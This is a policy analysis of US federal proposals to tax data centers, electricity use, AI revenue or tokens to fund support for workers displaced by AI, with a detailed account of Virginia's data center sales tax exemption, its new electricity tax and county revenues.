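A company that runs its own chatbot in its own data center has no sales from the data center to tax. A company could also reduce its taxable sales by selling computing power cheaply to a business it partly owns. To cover both cases, the white paper proposes estimating minimum receipts based on the data center's costs, then taxing either that estimate or the actual receipts, whichever is higher.

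Suppose a company has $1 billion of servers and the rules count $200 million of their cost each year. It spends another $100 million on power, wages and rent. With a profit markup of 20 percent, its minimum receipts would be $360 million. A 3 percent tax would cost it $10.8 million a year.

Five years of those payments would total about $47 million when discounted to the first year at 7 percent, or about $37 million if the company could deduct them from its taxable profits. Wyden would also end bonus depreciation on the same servers, which would cost the company $23 million.

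The Treasury would also keep the excise tax. If American data centers had $500 billion of similar equipment in use, the tax would raise about $5.4 billion a year. That is close to what the Tax Foundation expects Warner's S. 5054 to raise in each of its first four years, but Wyden's tax would continue raising money after that. The $5.4 billion estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate, markup and share of equipment costs.

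The minimum would apply to every site run by an operator with more than, for example, $25 billion of data center assets, and to any site where a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services used more than half of the site. The staff wanted to cover companies that control a data center through financing or guarantees without owning it. Lautz and colleagues warn that this could also cover many other businesses with complex financial ties to a data center.

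Companies could avoid the tax more simply by serving American customers from abroad. The white paper leaves foreign data centers for "further consideration," although it would tax services that data centers in space provide to Americans. A company that moved its servers to Canada would still lose bonus depreciation, as it would under current law, but it could escape the excise tax. Wyden's proposal therefore gives companies a stronger reason to leave than Warner's bills do. The staff expect other barriers to keep many companies in the United States.

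### The problem with taxing sales

Lautz and colleagues' main objection to Wyden's excise tax is that a tax on gross receipts ignores costs, so a rate that leaves one firm profitable can push another into a loss. Suppose two operators each have $100 million of sales and owe a 4 percent tax, or $4 million. An operator with a 10 percent profit margin earns $10 million before the tax and keeps $6 million. An operator with a 2 percent margin earns $2 million before the tax and loses $2 million after it.

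A lower rate would help, but would not remove the difference between firms:

| Profit margin before the tax | Share of profit taken by a 1% tax | By a 2% tax | By a 4% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 3% | 7% | 13% |

The figures in the table apply only if operators cannot raise their prices. Demand for AI is strong, so many could pass on some of the tax. An operator with a long fixed-price contract could not, and its margin might be thin because it had promised a large customer a low price.

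The October draft still has this problem if it taxes receipts without letting operators subtract their costs. The minimum receipts rule would make the problem worse in a bad year, because a large operator could owe tax on an assumed profit even though it lost money. Under Warner's bills, a company with no taxable profit would lose much less.

Gross receipts taxes have another drawback, which economists call pyramiding. When a tax applies at every stage of production, each firm pays tax on the tax already built into its suppliers' prices. Wyden's tax would mostly avoid this because it would apply to only one operator per data center and not to the customers' own sales.

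Taxing profits would treat the two operators more fairly. Congress could do that by raising the corporate tax rate, and the white paper presents the data center tax as an addition to such an increase. But a multinational company can often report its profits in another country, while the American data center that brings in the sales is hard to hide.

### Wyden's reasons and his critics

In the white paper laying out Wyden's case, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff say data center developers are taking land that could have gone to housing, competing with factories for skilled workers, and raising electricity prices for families and farms. They also predict "substantial workforce upheaval" from the technologies the data centers run. They argue that the government will need new revenue to deal with these problems, and that the companies building and benefiting from data centers are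 the logical ones to provide it.

They also argue that the companies can afford the tax. The largest operators are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers this year, and the staff do not expect the tax to end construction or cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

The argument is stronger for a tax on data centers than for a tax on their sales. An operator that recycled its water and built its own power plant would owe as much as a wasteful competitor with the same receipts. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported Wyden's tax but urged him to add one on energy.

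The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for property companies, objects to his calling the existing rules incentives. It argues that bonus depreciation and the rules for property trusts apply to many kinds of investment, so ending them for data centers alone would be a penalty. That is a fair description of those two changes, but it does not fit opportunity zones, which Congress created to steer investment toward particular places.

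Some opponents of new taxes agree with Wyden about subsidies. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would remove all the subsidies and expects companies to build data centers without them, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. But he warns that blocking data centers would send the jobs and tax revenue overseas.

### An income during retraining

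The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would change unemployment insurance for everyone, not only people who lose work to AI. It would set minimum standards for benefits, extend benefits during downturns and cover more kinds of workers. People who still did not qualify, including some gig workers, could get a new jobseeker's allowance. A program called Transition Wages would support people displaced by AI while they studied or retrained for better-paid work.

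If the law firm that bought document software laid off its 24-year-old paralegal and she enrolled in a nursing course, Warner's fund might pay her tuition, and Wyden's program would help pay her rent. Her classmate who never found a first job might get the jobseeker's allowance. The two plans would work better together, because free tuition does little for someone who can't afford to stop working.

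Transition Wages would require deciding which workers AI had displaced, a problem Warner avoided. A strict test would exclude people whose employers gave other reasons for a layoff, while a loose one would make the program a general benefit for anyone retraining. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement doesn't specify a test or the size of the payments.

The program could easily cost more than the tax would raise. Paying 500,000 people $500 a week for a year would cost $13 billion, more than twice the $5.4 billion in the earlier example. Extended unemployment benefits in a recession would cost even more.

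Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts cosponsored the workers' bill. Their support gives it much more weight within the party than Warner's bills had in the summer, when he had no cosponsors. But the draft was released only ten weeks before the end of the Congress, so it is mostly a plan for the next one.

### Taxing electricity

Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use in a May essay for Time magazine, along with a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations. The largest operators would pay the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. Warren would spend the money on many things, including health care, education and unemployment insurance.

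Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a specific version in August as H.R. 10102. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centers that can draw more than 1 megawatt. A data center running steadily at 100 megawatts would owe about $8.8 million a year. If it normally paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would raise its power bill by an eighth.

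The bill would divide the money equally among five funds, for conservation land, affordable housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and loan guarantees for energy technology. None of it would go to displaced workers. Leddy reports that Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year, which would give each fund about $352 million. That total implies data centers use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and revenue would grow if they used more.

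Electricity is the easiest of these bases to measure, because every large data center has meters. The operator would pay the tax and then try to recover the cost from customers. It could not avoid the tax by generating its own power, since the bill taxes the electricity a data center uses, whatever the source. It could owe less by using more efficient chips or cooling, but most people would welcome that.

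The 1-megawatt threshold offers a better way to avoid the tax. A site just above it would owe tax on all of its electricity, about $88,000 a year if it runs constantly, while a site just below would owe nothing. An owner might split a small data center into two facilities to stay under the threshold, and the bill has no rule for when neighboring buildings count as one. This would matter little for a giant AI campus, because its owner could not plausibly claim that it was hundreds of separate sites.

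The tax also does not distinguish between clean and dirty power, or between AI and other computing. A data center storing payroll records would pay the same rate as one running software that replaces payroll clerks. This is reasonable as a charge for the burden data centers place on the grid, but it is a crude way to make the companies that profit from automation pay for its effects.

### Taxing tokens

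Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would tax AI companies instead of data centers. On August 6 he introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs, who sponsored the House version of Warner's commission bill.

The bill is best known as a tax on tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. A token is often a word or part of one. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, and Casar argued in The American Prospect that this proves the government could tax tokens.

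A company would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or less and would rise with unemployment.

For most companies, this would amount to a sales tax. A company that sold $100 million of tokens at their market value would owe $2 million by the token method and $3 million by the revenue method, and would pay the larger amount. The token method would produce the larger bill only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the company's AI revenue, which could happen if the company gave away a lot of free use and the free tokens counted. The revenue method has the same flaw as Wyden's tax, because an AI developer that was losing money would still owe 3 percent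 of its sales.

Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that he included both methods to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token reliably. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Casar's revenue method largely answers this objection, but a company that sells word processing software with an AI assistant would have to decide how much of the price was for the assistant, and it would have an incentive to choose a low number.

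Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because the developer may not sell anything. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company would pay the tax if it used such a model to reduce workforce costs. This is the only one of these taxes that would aim directly at employers who replace people, but it would also be the hardest to enforce. For example, a law firm could run a downloaded model, stop hiring paralegals and claim that it wanted the software for accuracy.

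The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the agency that employed millions of Americans on public projects in the 1930s. The new agency would make grants to local governments, nonprofits and others to create jobs in areas such as home building, child care and elder care. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary of the bill, up to 20 percent of the money could go to training under WIOA, the law Warner's fund proposal would amend.

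Because the rates would rise with unemployment, the jobs program could grow when more people needed it. Warner's fund would not be tied to unemployment. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Another pandemic, for example, would raise AI companies' taxes just as their customers were cutting back. According to PRIA, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would partly solve this problem.

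Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, argued that the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong. That is true only if AI companies' sales also disappoint. If AI made workers more productive without replacing them, sales could soar while unemployment stayed low, and the 3 percent tax would still raise a lot of money.

Some people in the industry are open to a tax on AI use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, although it would cost his own company money. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its own token use.

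### A one-time tax on stock

In June, Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, defined to include data centers, AI services and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Sanders would pay Americans directly unless Congress chose another use, whereas Casar would spend his revenue on jobs.

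Existing shareholders would find it hard to pass this tax on to customers, because the company would owe it no matter how much it sold afterward. A tax on existing wealth also does little to discourage work or investment if people believe it will happen only once, but investors who had just lost half of their shares might not believe that. A company close to the $200 million threshold would also have good reason to stay below it or split up.

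OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed with him that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Republicans have generally been less supportive of taxing the industry. Mike Rounds, who sponsored the commission bill with Warner, told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI development and drive it elsewhere. But Josh Hawley, Warner's partner on the bill about reporting layoffs, called the push to tax the companies "not bad."

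### Whether taxing automation makes sense

*Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, 1971) makes the classic argument against these taxes, showing that under certain conditions a government should not tax the things businesses use to make other things. Suppose a law firm can pay $90 for software to review some documents or $100 for a paralegal to do it. Without taxes, the firm chooses the software, which saves $10 worth of resources. A 15 percent tax on the software would raise its price to $103.50, so the firm would hire the paralegal instead. The government would collect nothing from the software, and the $10 saving would be lost.

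A government that wants to help the paralegal can do it more cheaply by letting the firm use the software and taxing people's incomes or spending. This conclusion assumes that the government has those other taxes available and sets them well, and that it can tax away any pure profits. Real tax systems fall far short of these conditions, so the theorem is a good reason to ask for a justification before taxing an input, but it doesn't prove that no justification exists.

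Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) offered a possible justification in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They estimated that after the 2017 tax cuts, the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. If $25 of the paralegal's $100 and $5 of the software's $90 were tax, her work would cost $75 before tax and the software $85. The law firm would still buy the software because it is $10 cheaper with tax included, but that choice would waste $10 in resources.

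Bill Gates recently made the same complaint, that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," and it is one of Casar's arguments for his bill. It is also the best economic argument for ending bonus depreciation. But Acemoglu and his coauthors would rather reduce taxes on labor and raise them on capital generally, with a tax on automation as a fallback. Their argument applies only to machines that replace people. A data center may also run software that helps nurses do more, and taxing the data center would make that software more expensive.

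Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) argued for a temporary tax on robots in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* In their model, older workers chose routine occupations before automation became cheap and can no longer switch. The government cannot send money directly to everyone in those occupations, so a tax on robots helps by keeping up demand for their work. Young people can choose other careers, so the best tax on robots is zero once the older workers have retired.

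The five-year limit in S. 5055 looks like this kind of temporary tax, but five years is too short, since a 45-year-old paralegal, for example, may have 20 years left to work. American payroll evidence also fits the model poorly, because people in their early twenties, whom the model expects to adapt, seem to be faring worst. A graduate who has just paid for a degree may be less free to change careers than the model assumes, but is still much freer than someone in midcareer.

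Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood look further ahead in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They argue that if AI replaced most human work, governments could no longer rely on taxing wages and should tax consumption more. If AI systems later produced most of the economy's output and used a growing share of it themselves, human consumption would also become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing resource, since taking too much too early leaves less to collect later.

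With national unemployment at 4 percent, the United States is far from either stage. Their analysis is a reason to prepare to collect taxes from AI but wait to raise them. It also suggests that Casar's bill should distinguish between tokens used by households and tokens used by businesses, which it currently does not. Taxing the tokens of a household that pays for a chatbot resembles an ordinary sales tax, because the household is consuming something. A law firm uses tokens as an input, and taxing them creates the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees described.

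Several tax specialists would rather change general tax rules than tax AI specifically. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution would revise capital taxes instead, because they warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. The ITEP, a left-leaning tax policy group, also favors capital tax reforms that would be worthwhile with or without AI. These reforms would tax the gains from AI no matter who received them, including the partners of a law firm. But Congress has debated most of them for years without passing them, and displaced workers need help sooner than a complete overhaul of the tax code would allow.

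### Who should pay

In March, Warner chose data centers to pay for the disruption because they were easy to tax. An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 a month on an AI service. The AI company pays $400 of that to a data center operator, which spends $200 on servers and $40 on 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The figure for Wyden's tax assumes a 3 percent rate and leaves out his changes to other tax breaks.

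| Sponsor | What the government would tax | Who would owe it | Monthly cost | A way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Server purchases, through slower deductions | Owner of the equipment | $4.60 | Keep AI below 20 percent of the site |
| Salinas | Electricity | Data center | $5 | Divide a small site into smaller ones |
| Wyden | Data center sales | Data center operator | $12 | Serve Americans from abroad |
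| Casar | AI sales or token value | AI company | $30 | Count AI revenue as revenue from other software |

The law firm that stopped hiring paralegals would owe the government nothing under any of these proposals, but it might still pay indirectly. While computing power is scarce, data center operators are probably already charging as much as customers will bear, so a new tax would come mostly out of their profits. Over several years, the tax would lead them to build less, prices would rise, and more of the cost would reach the AI company and then the law firm. Chip makers would also lose some sales.

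Warner's choice of taxpayer therefore matters less than it seems to, because a tax on any business in the chain partly spreads to the others. How closely the tax follows the use of AI matters more. Casar's tax on sales follows it most closely, since it grows with what customers pay for AI and would not apply to a data center that stored medical records. AI companies are also easy enough to find. However, a tax on sales would lead to more disputes over which sales count as AI.

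Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what they want a tax to do. Warner's March remarks are a good example, because he wanted one tax to help both displaced workers and communities. An electricity tax would be a sensible way to charge data centers for the strain they put on nearby communities. A modest tax on AI sales would be a better source of money for displaced workers than either of Warner's bills, and it would not need to rise until AI was clearly displacing many more workers.

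## How Virginia and Henrico County already tax data centers

Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which saved operators $1.9 billion in the year to June 2025. Since July 2026 the state has taxed the electricity data centers use, which can raise up to $600 million a year. Counties tax the computers, and Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year. Henrico County, which Warner cited in March, has put some of its data center tax revenue into affordable housing. The money goes to places with data centers or to the state's general budget, and none is set aside for people who lose their jobs to AI.

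### The sales tax exemption

Virginia created the exemption in 2008 to help rural Mecklenburg County compete for an Apple data center. The Cardinal News opinion column *A state study found that data center tax break* (2026) recounts that Apple chose North Carolina, though Microsoft later built in Mecklenburg. Lawmakers offered the exemption statewide in 2010 and opened it in 2013 to companies that rent space in someone else's data center. It expires in 2035.

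To qualify for the exemption, an operator must invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. In economically distressed areas, about $70 million and 10 jobs are enough. The exemption covers servers, network equipment, cooling systems and generators, including replacements. These rules appear in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

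The exemption has cost far more than lawmakers expected when they renewed it in 2016. The forecast then was $56.6 million for 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a left-leaning policy group in Richmond. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) put the cost at $1.29 billion for fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025, about 34 times the 2021 forecast. Those totals rely on figures that operators reported and the state did not check.

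The $1.94 billion includes local and regional sales tax. If the state's share was the same as in 2023, the state gave up about $1.4 billion.

The exemption saves an operator about $59 million on $1 billion of servers. The operator could have deducted that sales tax from its federal profits, so the net saving is closer to $46 million. If Congress passed one of Warner's bills and Virginia kept its exemption, that saving would still be about twice the $23 million the operator would lose without bonus depreciation.

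### Whether the exemption brought in the investment

Operators reported investing $80.6 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The dispute is over how much of it would have come anyway.

In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), JLARC estimated that the exemption was responsible for "up to 90 percent" of the economic activity at the data centers that used it. It compared the tax savings with the centers' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale from national research on business incentives. That method leaves out Northern Virginia's other attractions, such as its fiber network, relatively cheap power and federal customers. In the study's summary, JLARC called the exemption "relatively effective" but warned that there was too little information to measure its full economic benefit.

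The Virginia Department of Taxation treated "up to 90 percent" as 90 percent. It then calculated that, without the exemption, the state and its localities would have lost a net of nearly $1.3 billion from two years of investment. The table repeats the calculation with lower percentages. With the exemption, governments keep $2.11 billion over the period after subtracting its cost.

| Share of investment the exemption caused | Net revenue without the exemption | Gain or loss from having it |
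|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.86 billion | +$1.25 billion |
| 75% | $2.14 billion | −$0.03 billion |
| 50% | $4.29 billion | −$2.18 billion |

The exemption pays for itself only if it caused at least three-quarters of the investment. The required share may be even higher, because the department counts taxes from jobs that already existed, assuming that a data center might close if it stopped replacing its equipment.

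The department expects these investments to generate $5.3 billion in tax revenue. Local governments get $3.6 billion of that, mostly through property taxes, and the state gets $1.7 billion. The state gave up about $2.4 billion, so by these figures it would lose money even if the exemption had caused all of the investment, while the counties would gain.

The auditors' estimates of the state's return have been falling. They estimated in 2019 that each dollar of the exemption returned 72 cents in state revenue, and in 2024 that it returned 48 cents. By November 2026 the figure was 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

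Defenders of the exemption prefer to judge it by personal income. Cardinal News pointed out that each $1 million of the exemption produces $6.1 million in personal income, more than any other kind of state incentive except grants. But that income goes to workers and business owners, and the state collects only a small part of it in tax, so a legislator deciding whether the budget can afford the exemption needs the other figure.

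Competition between states is the best argument for keeping the sales tax exemption. JLARC counts 34 states that exempt data centers from sales tax, including all of Virginia's neighbors, and four more that have no sales tax. California and northern New Jersey offer no exemption, and their data center markets are small for places so close to big customers, although other costs there may be part of the reason. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption decided their choice between otherwise similar sites.

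That argument has less force against a federal tax. If Virginia alone ended its exemption, a company could avoid the tax by building in Ohio or North Carolina, but Warner's bills would apply equally in all 50 states. The argument also weakens as other states reconsider their exemptions. Governors in Illinois and Arizona called this year for pausing or ending theirs, according to *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers* (Diaz and Levy, 2026).

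### The 2026 budget fight

In February the Virginia Senate proposed a budget that would end the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Twenty-one Democrats and seven Republicans voted to end it. The House of Delegates, which Democrats also control, wanted to keep it, which left a gap of more than $1 billion between the two budgets.

Senator Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, led the push for repeal. She asked what the Senate was supposed to cut instead, listing items such as raises for teachers and help with health insurance. Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, was wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. The electrical workers' union lobbied to protect the industry. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said taxing the equipment would "effectively halt investment."

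Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican, thought that was nonsense and told the Associated Press, "This ain't going to slow this train down one iota." In March, while repeal was still possible, Amazon bought land for another data center in Northern Virginia. One purchase is weak evidence, but it fits Stuart's view better than the coalition's.

The impasse lasted four months and nearly closed the state government for the first time in its history. House Speaker Don Scott called it "a civil war among Democrats." In June, Lucas held town halls around the state and told the governor to "read the damn room," according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside the fight over Virginia's data centers*. *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026) reported that senators discussed a $1.7 billion "impact fee" spread over two years. The two chambers settled on a smaller tax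 on electricity and left the exemption unchanged.

The budget passed on June 22, by 23 to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House. Spanberger signed it on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). She said she had first proposed the electricity tax in the spring and that no other state had one like it.

Neither side was satisfied. Josh Levi, the coalition's president, said the deal showed that Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner." Clean Virginia, which campaigns for renewable energy, said the industry had come out ahead, according to Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget* (2026). State figures support Clean Virginia's view, since finance staff expected the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and the new tax would recover less than half of that.

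### How the electricity tax works

The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10% more than Salinas's federal bill would charge. It applies to electricity that data centers use from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) counts a site as a data center if its power and cooling equipment has a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. It exempts sites that mainly provide internet access or communications. Operators that generate their own power must also pay.

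A data center running steadily at 100 megawatts owes about $9.6 million a year. Where several companies share a building, the one responsible for the electric bill pays the tax and will presumably try to recover it from its tenants.

The state can keep only $600 million a year from the tax. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, it reaches that limit once data centers have used about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get $280 million back in the following fiscal year, without interest. The refund would lower their effective rate to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

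The money goes into the state's general fund and pays for much of the extra spending the Senate had wanted, according to The Franklin News-Post. Part of it helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. Dwayne Yancey, Cardinal News' founding editor, warned in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* (2026) that this arrangement could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built.

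The cap makes this less likely than it sounds. Lawmakers budgeted for the full $600 million in each year, so they expect to reach the limit. Once they do, another data center adds nothing to the state's revenue and only lowers everyone else's share of the tax. The state still has a reason to keep the data centers it has. People will also still need health insurance when the tax expires in 2028, and the state will have to make up the missing $600 million.

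It is too soon to know whether the tax has changed companies' building plans. The first payments were due in September, and a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so companies chose the sites now under construction before the tax existed. For an operator that normally pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would raise the power bill by about 14 percent. That increase is noticeable but small compared with the price of AI servers, and the tax may lapse in two years.

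Lawmakers may still change the exemption. The budget requires a joint subcommittee on tax policy to review it, and tensions between Lucas and House members flared at the subcommittee's October meeting. Kutner (2026) reports in *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* that Delegate Vivian Watts, who chairs the House Finance Committee, called data centers a Trojan horse and said, "We have leverage we never had before." Senator Danica Roem plans to propose repeal again next year. Spanberger has come out against banning data centers, Rowe (2026) reported in July in *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals*.

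### How counties tax the computers

Virginia's counties collect a yearly tax on business equipment, including computers, as well as a tax on land and buildings. Each county sets its own rate and decides how quickly a computer loses value for tax purposes.

Suppose a county taxes servers at $4 per $100 of value, and values them at 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year, 40 percent in the second, and so on down to 10 percent in the fifth. A data center with $150 million of new servers would pay $3 million in the first year and $9 million over five years. When the company replaced the servers, the payments would start again at $3 million.

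Counties can compete for data centers by cutting this rate, and some have cut it to almost nothing. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring one Virginia county $10.8 million over five years and another only $0.4 million. The exemption waives roughly $9 million in sales tax on that equipment. In the low-rate county, the public gets back $0.4 million, plus whatever the building and the jobs bring in.

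The revenue also depends on how often companies buy new servers. Operators usually replace them about every five years, but the Virginia Department of Taxation notes that more companies are waiting longer. If the operator in the example kept its servers for seven years and the county continued to value them at 10 percent of their price, the average yearly payment would fall by about a fifth.

### Henrico's housing fund

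Henrico used data center revenue to set up an affordable housing trust fund. Loudoun and Prince William counties used theirs to lower property tax rates and build up reserves, and Mecklenburg County used its revenue to build schools.

How many homes such a fund can pay for depends heavily on the county's tax rate. On $150 million of equipment, the highest-taxing county would collect $10.8 million and the lowest-taxing county would collect $0.4 million. If each home needed a $100,000 subsidy, that would pay for 108 homes in the first county and four in the second. A county that cuts its rate to attract data centers would need a great many of them to fund the housing it promises.

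Outsiders often cannot check how good a deal a county has made. JLARC withheld some counties' data center revenue to protect taxpayers' confidentiality, and Warner's disclosure rules would not change that. Henrico's fund shows that a county can use data center revenue to provide a benefit residents can see, as Warner wanted. But that benefit may be small compared with the burdens data centers place on their neighbors, and the county might have been able to pay for the housing in some other way.

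Henrico's approach has one advantage over Warner's plan: the county controls both the tax and the spending, so it can put money into housing without a vote in Congress. If residents decide that noise barriers or schools matter more, they can press their elected local board to redirect the money.

### Loudoun's dependence

Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun County's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, compared with 7 percent in Prince William and less than 1 percent in at least one other county with an established market. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun expects data centers to bring in $1.3 billion this year.

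Data centers are an unusually easy source of revenue for a county because they add few students to schools and few cars to roads, so they cost little in services. But relying on one industry for nearly a third of its revenue leaves Loudoun exposed to decisions it does not control. If companies kept their servers longer, moved work to cheaper places or bought less after the AI boom, the county's tax base would shrink within a few years.

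If data center tax revenue fell by one-fifth, Loudoun would lose $260 million a year. The county would have to draw on its reserves, cut services or raise taxes on homeowners, who are used to lower rates. So its board may find it hard to refuse new data centers, even when neighbors object.

The state's new electricity tax adds to the strain between Loudoun and the rest of Virginia. Most of the revenue comes from data centers in Loudoun and Prince William but pays for services across the state, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. Residents of the two counties live with most of the noise and power lines, and they share the revenue with everyone else. But taxpayers across Virginia have been paying for an exemption that mainly enriched those counties.

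### What residents object to

About a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes. The data centers' cooling equipment makes a constant low hum that rarely breaks local noise rules, because counties wrote those rules for noise like parties and barking dogs. Counties can usually fine violators at most $500, too little to matter to a company with a billion dollars of servers. The June budget required state regulators to write noise standards for data centers.

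Higher power bills affect many more people. Consultants for JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of the existing system's costs. But they forecast that demand for power in Virginia would double within ten years if nothing held it back, mostly because of data centers. Utilities would have to build power plants and transmission lines, and would recover much of the cost from all their customers. A typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

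The electricity tax could offset some of that if the state returned it to residents. Divided equally among Virginia's 8.8 million people, $600 million is about $68 each, or $170 for a household of 2.5 people. That would roughly cover the low estimate. But the state is spending the money on other things, and the tax expires 12 years before 2040.

Some common complaints are less well supported. Most data centers use no more water than a large office building, although a few use much more. Data centers' backup diesel generators account for less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's emissions of nitrogen oxides.

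The Data Center Coalition answers critics with figures from the same study: 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in wages and other labor income, and $9.1 billion added to the state's economy each year. Of those jobs, 59,000 come from building and equipping data centers, not from running them. About 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of construction, while a finished building of 250,000 square feet needs about 50. To keep the construction jobs, Virginia would have to keep building data centers at the same pace, which many of their neighbors want to stop.

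Operators using the exemption reported 9,395 permanent jobs in fiscal 2025. The year's tax savings come to about $207,000 per job, roughly twice those workers' average pay. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out construction workers and suppliers, but it shows that the case for data centers depends on construction and local tax revenue, and hardly at all on permanent jobs.

### Neighbors and displaced workers

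Suppose a law firm in Roanoke, Virginia, stops hiring paralegals because it uses an AI service that runs in Loudoun. Loudoun collects property tax on the servers and can use it to fund schools or lower tax rates, but Roanoke collects nothing from them. A paralegal who loses her job there might get cheaper health insurance from the state's electricity tax, but so might someone whose job is safe. If the firm were in Ohio, she would get nothing from Virginia.

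Poorer parts of the state cannot easily fix this by attracting data centers. Companies want large, flat sites close to high-voltage power lines, and much of Southwest Virginia has neither. In 2020 lawmakers lowered the exemption's thresholds for distressed areas, but very few data centers have qualified under the new terms. Training AI models doesn't require a site near customers, so some remote counties may have a better chance in the future. Even then, the tax revenue would depend on where companies put their servers, regardless of where people lost their jobs.

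A construction boom does create work that some displaced people could do. Electricians in Northern Virginia start at about $24 an hour and can earn $56 once fully trained, and their union has expanded its apprenticeship classes from 300 people to 500. A 24-year-old paralegal might train as an electrician if she were willing to move and start again. That would suit fewer 50-year-olds, and the jobs would last only as long as companies kept building.

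Local taxes are a good way to compensate people who live near data centers, because the county affected by a data center can also tax what is inside it. Higher power bills affect a utility's whole territory, so the state is better placed to address them. Job losses can happen anywhere in the country, and only a federal program can reach all of them. Warner's fund could at least send money to Roanoke or Ohio, even if its formulas respond slowly to job losses caused by AI.

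## What earlier programs did for displaced workers

Whether Warner's fund would help displaced workers depends on what the money paid for, and some of its tools have worked before. Programs that train people for one industry, with employers closely involved, have raised earnings by thousands of dollars a year in randomized trials. Wage insurance has helped older workers return to jobs sooner, and short courses that lead to a recognized credential also look worthwhile. Ordinary federal training has a more mixed record. Most of this evidence comes from factory workers and people in low-paid jobs, while Warner is mainly worried about office workers.

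### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest precedent for the fund is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program begun under President John F. Kennedy for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, describes it as part of a bargain in which the government opened the country to trade and promised to help the workers who lost out.

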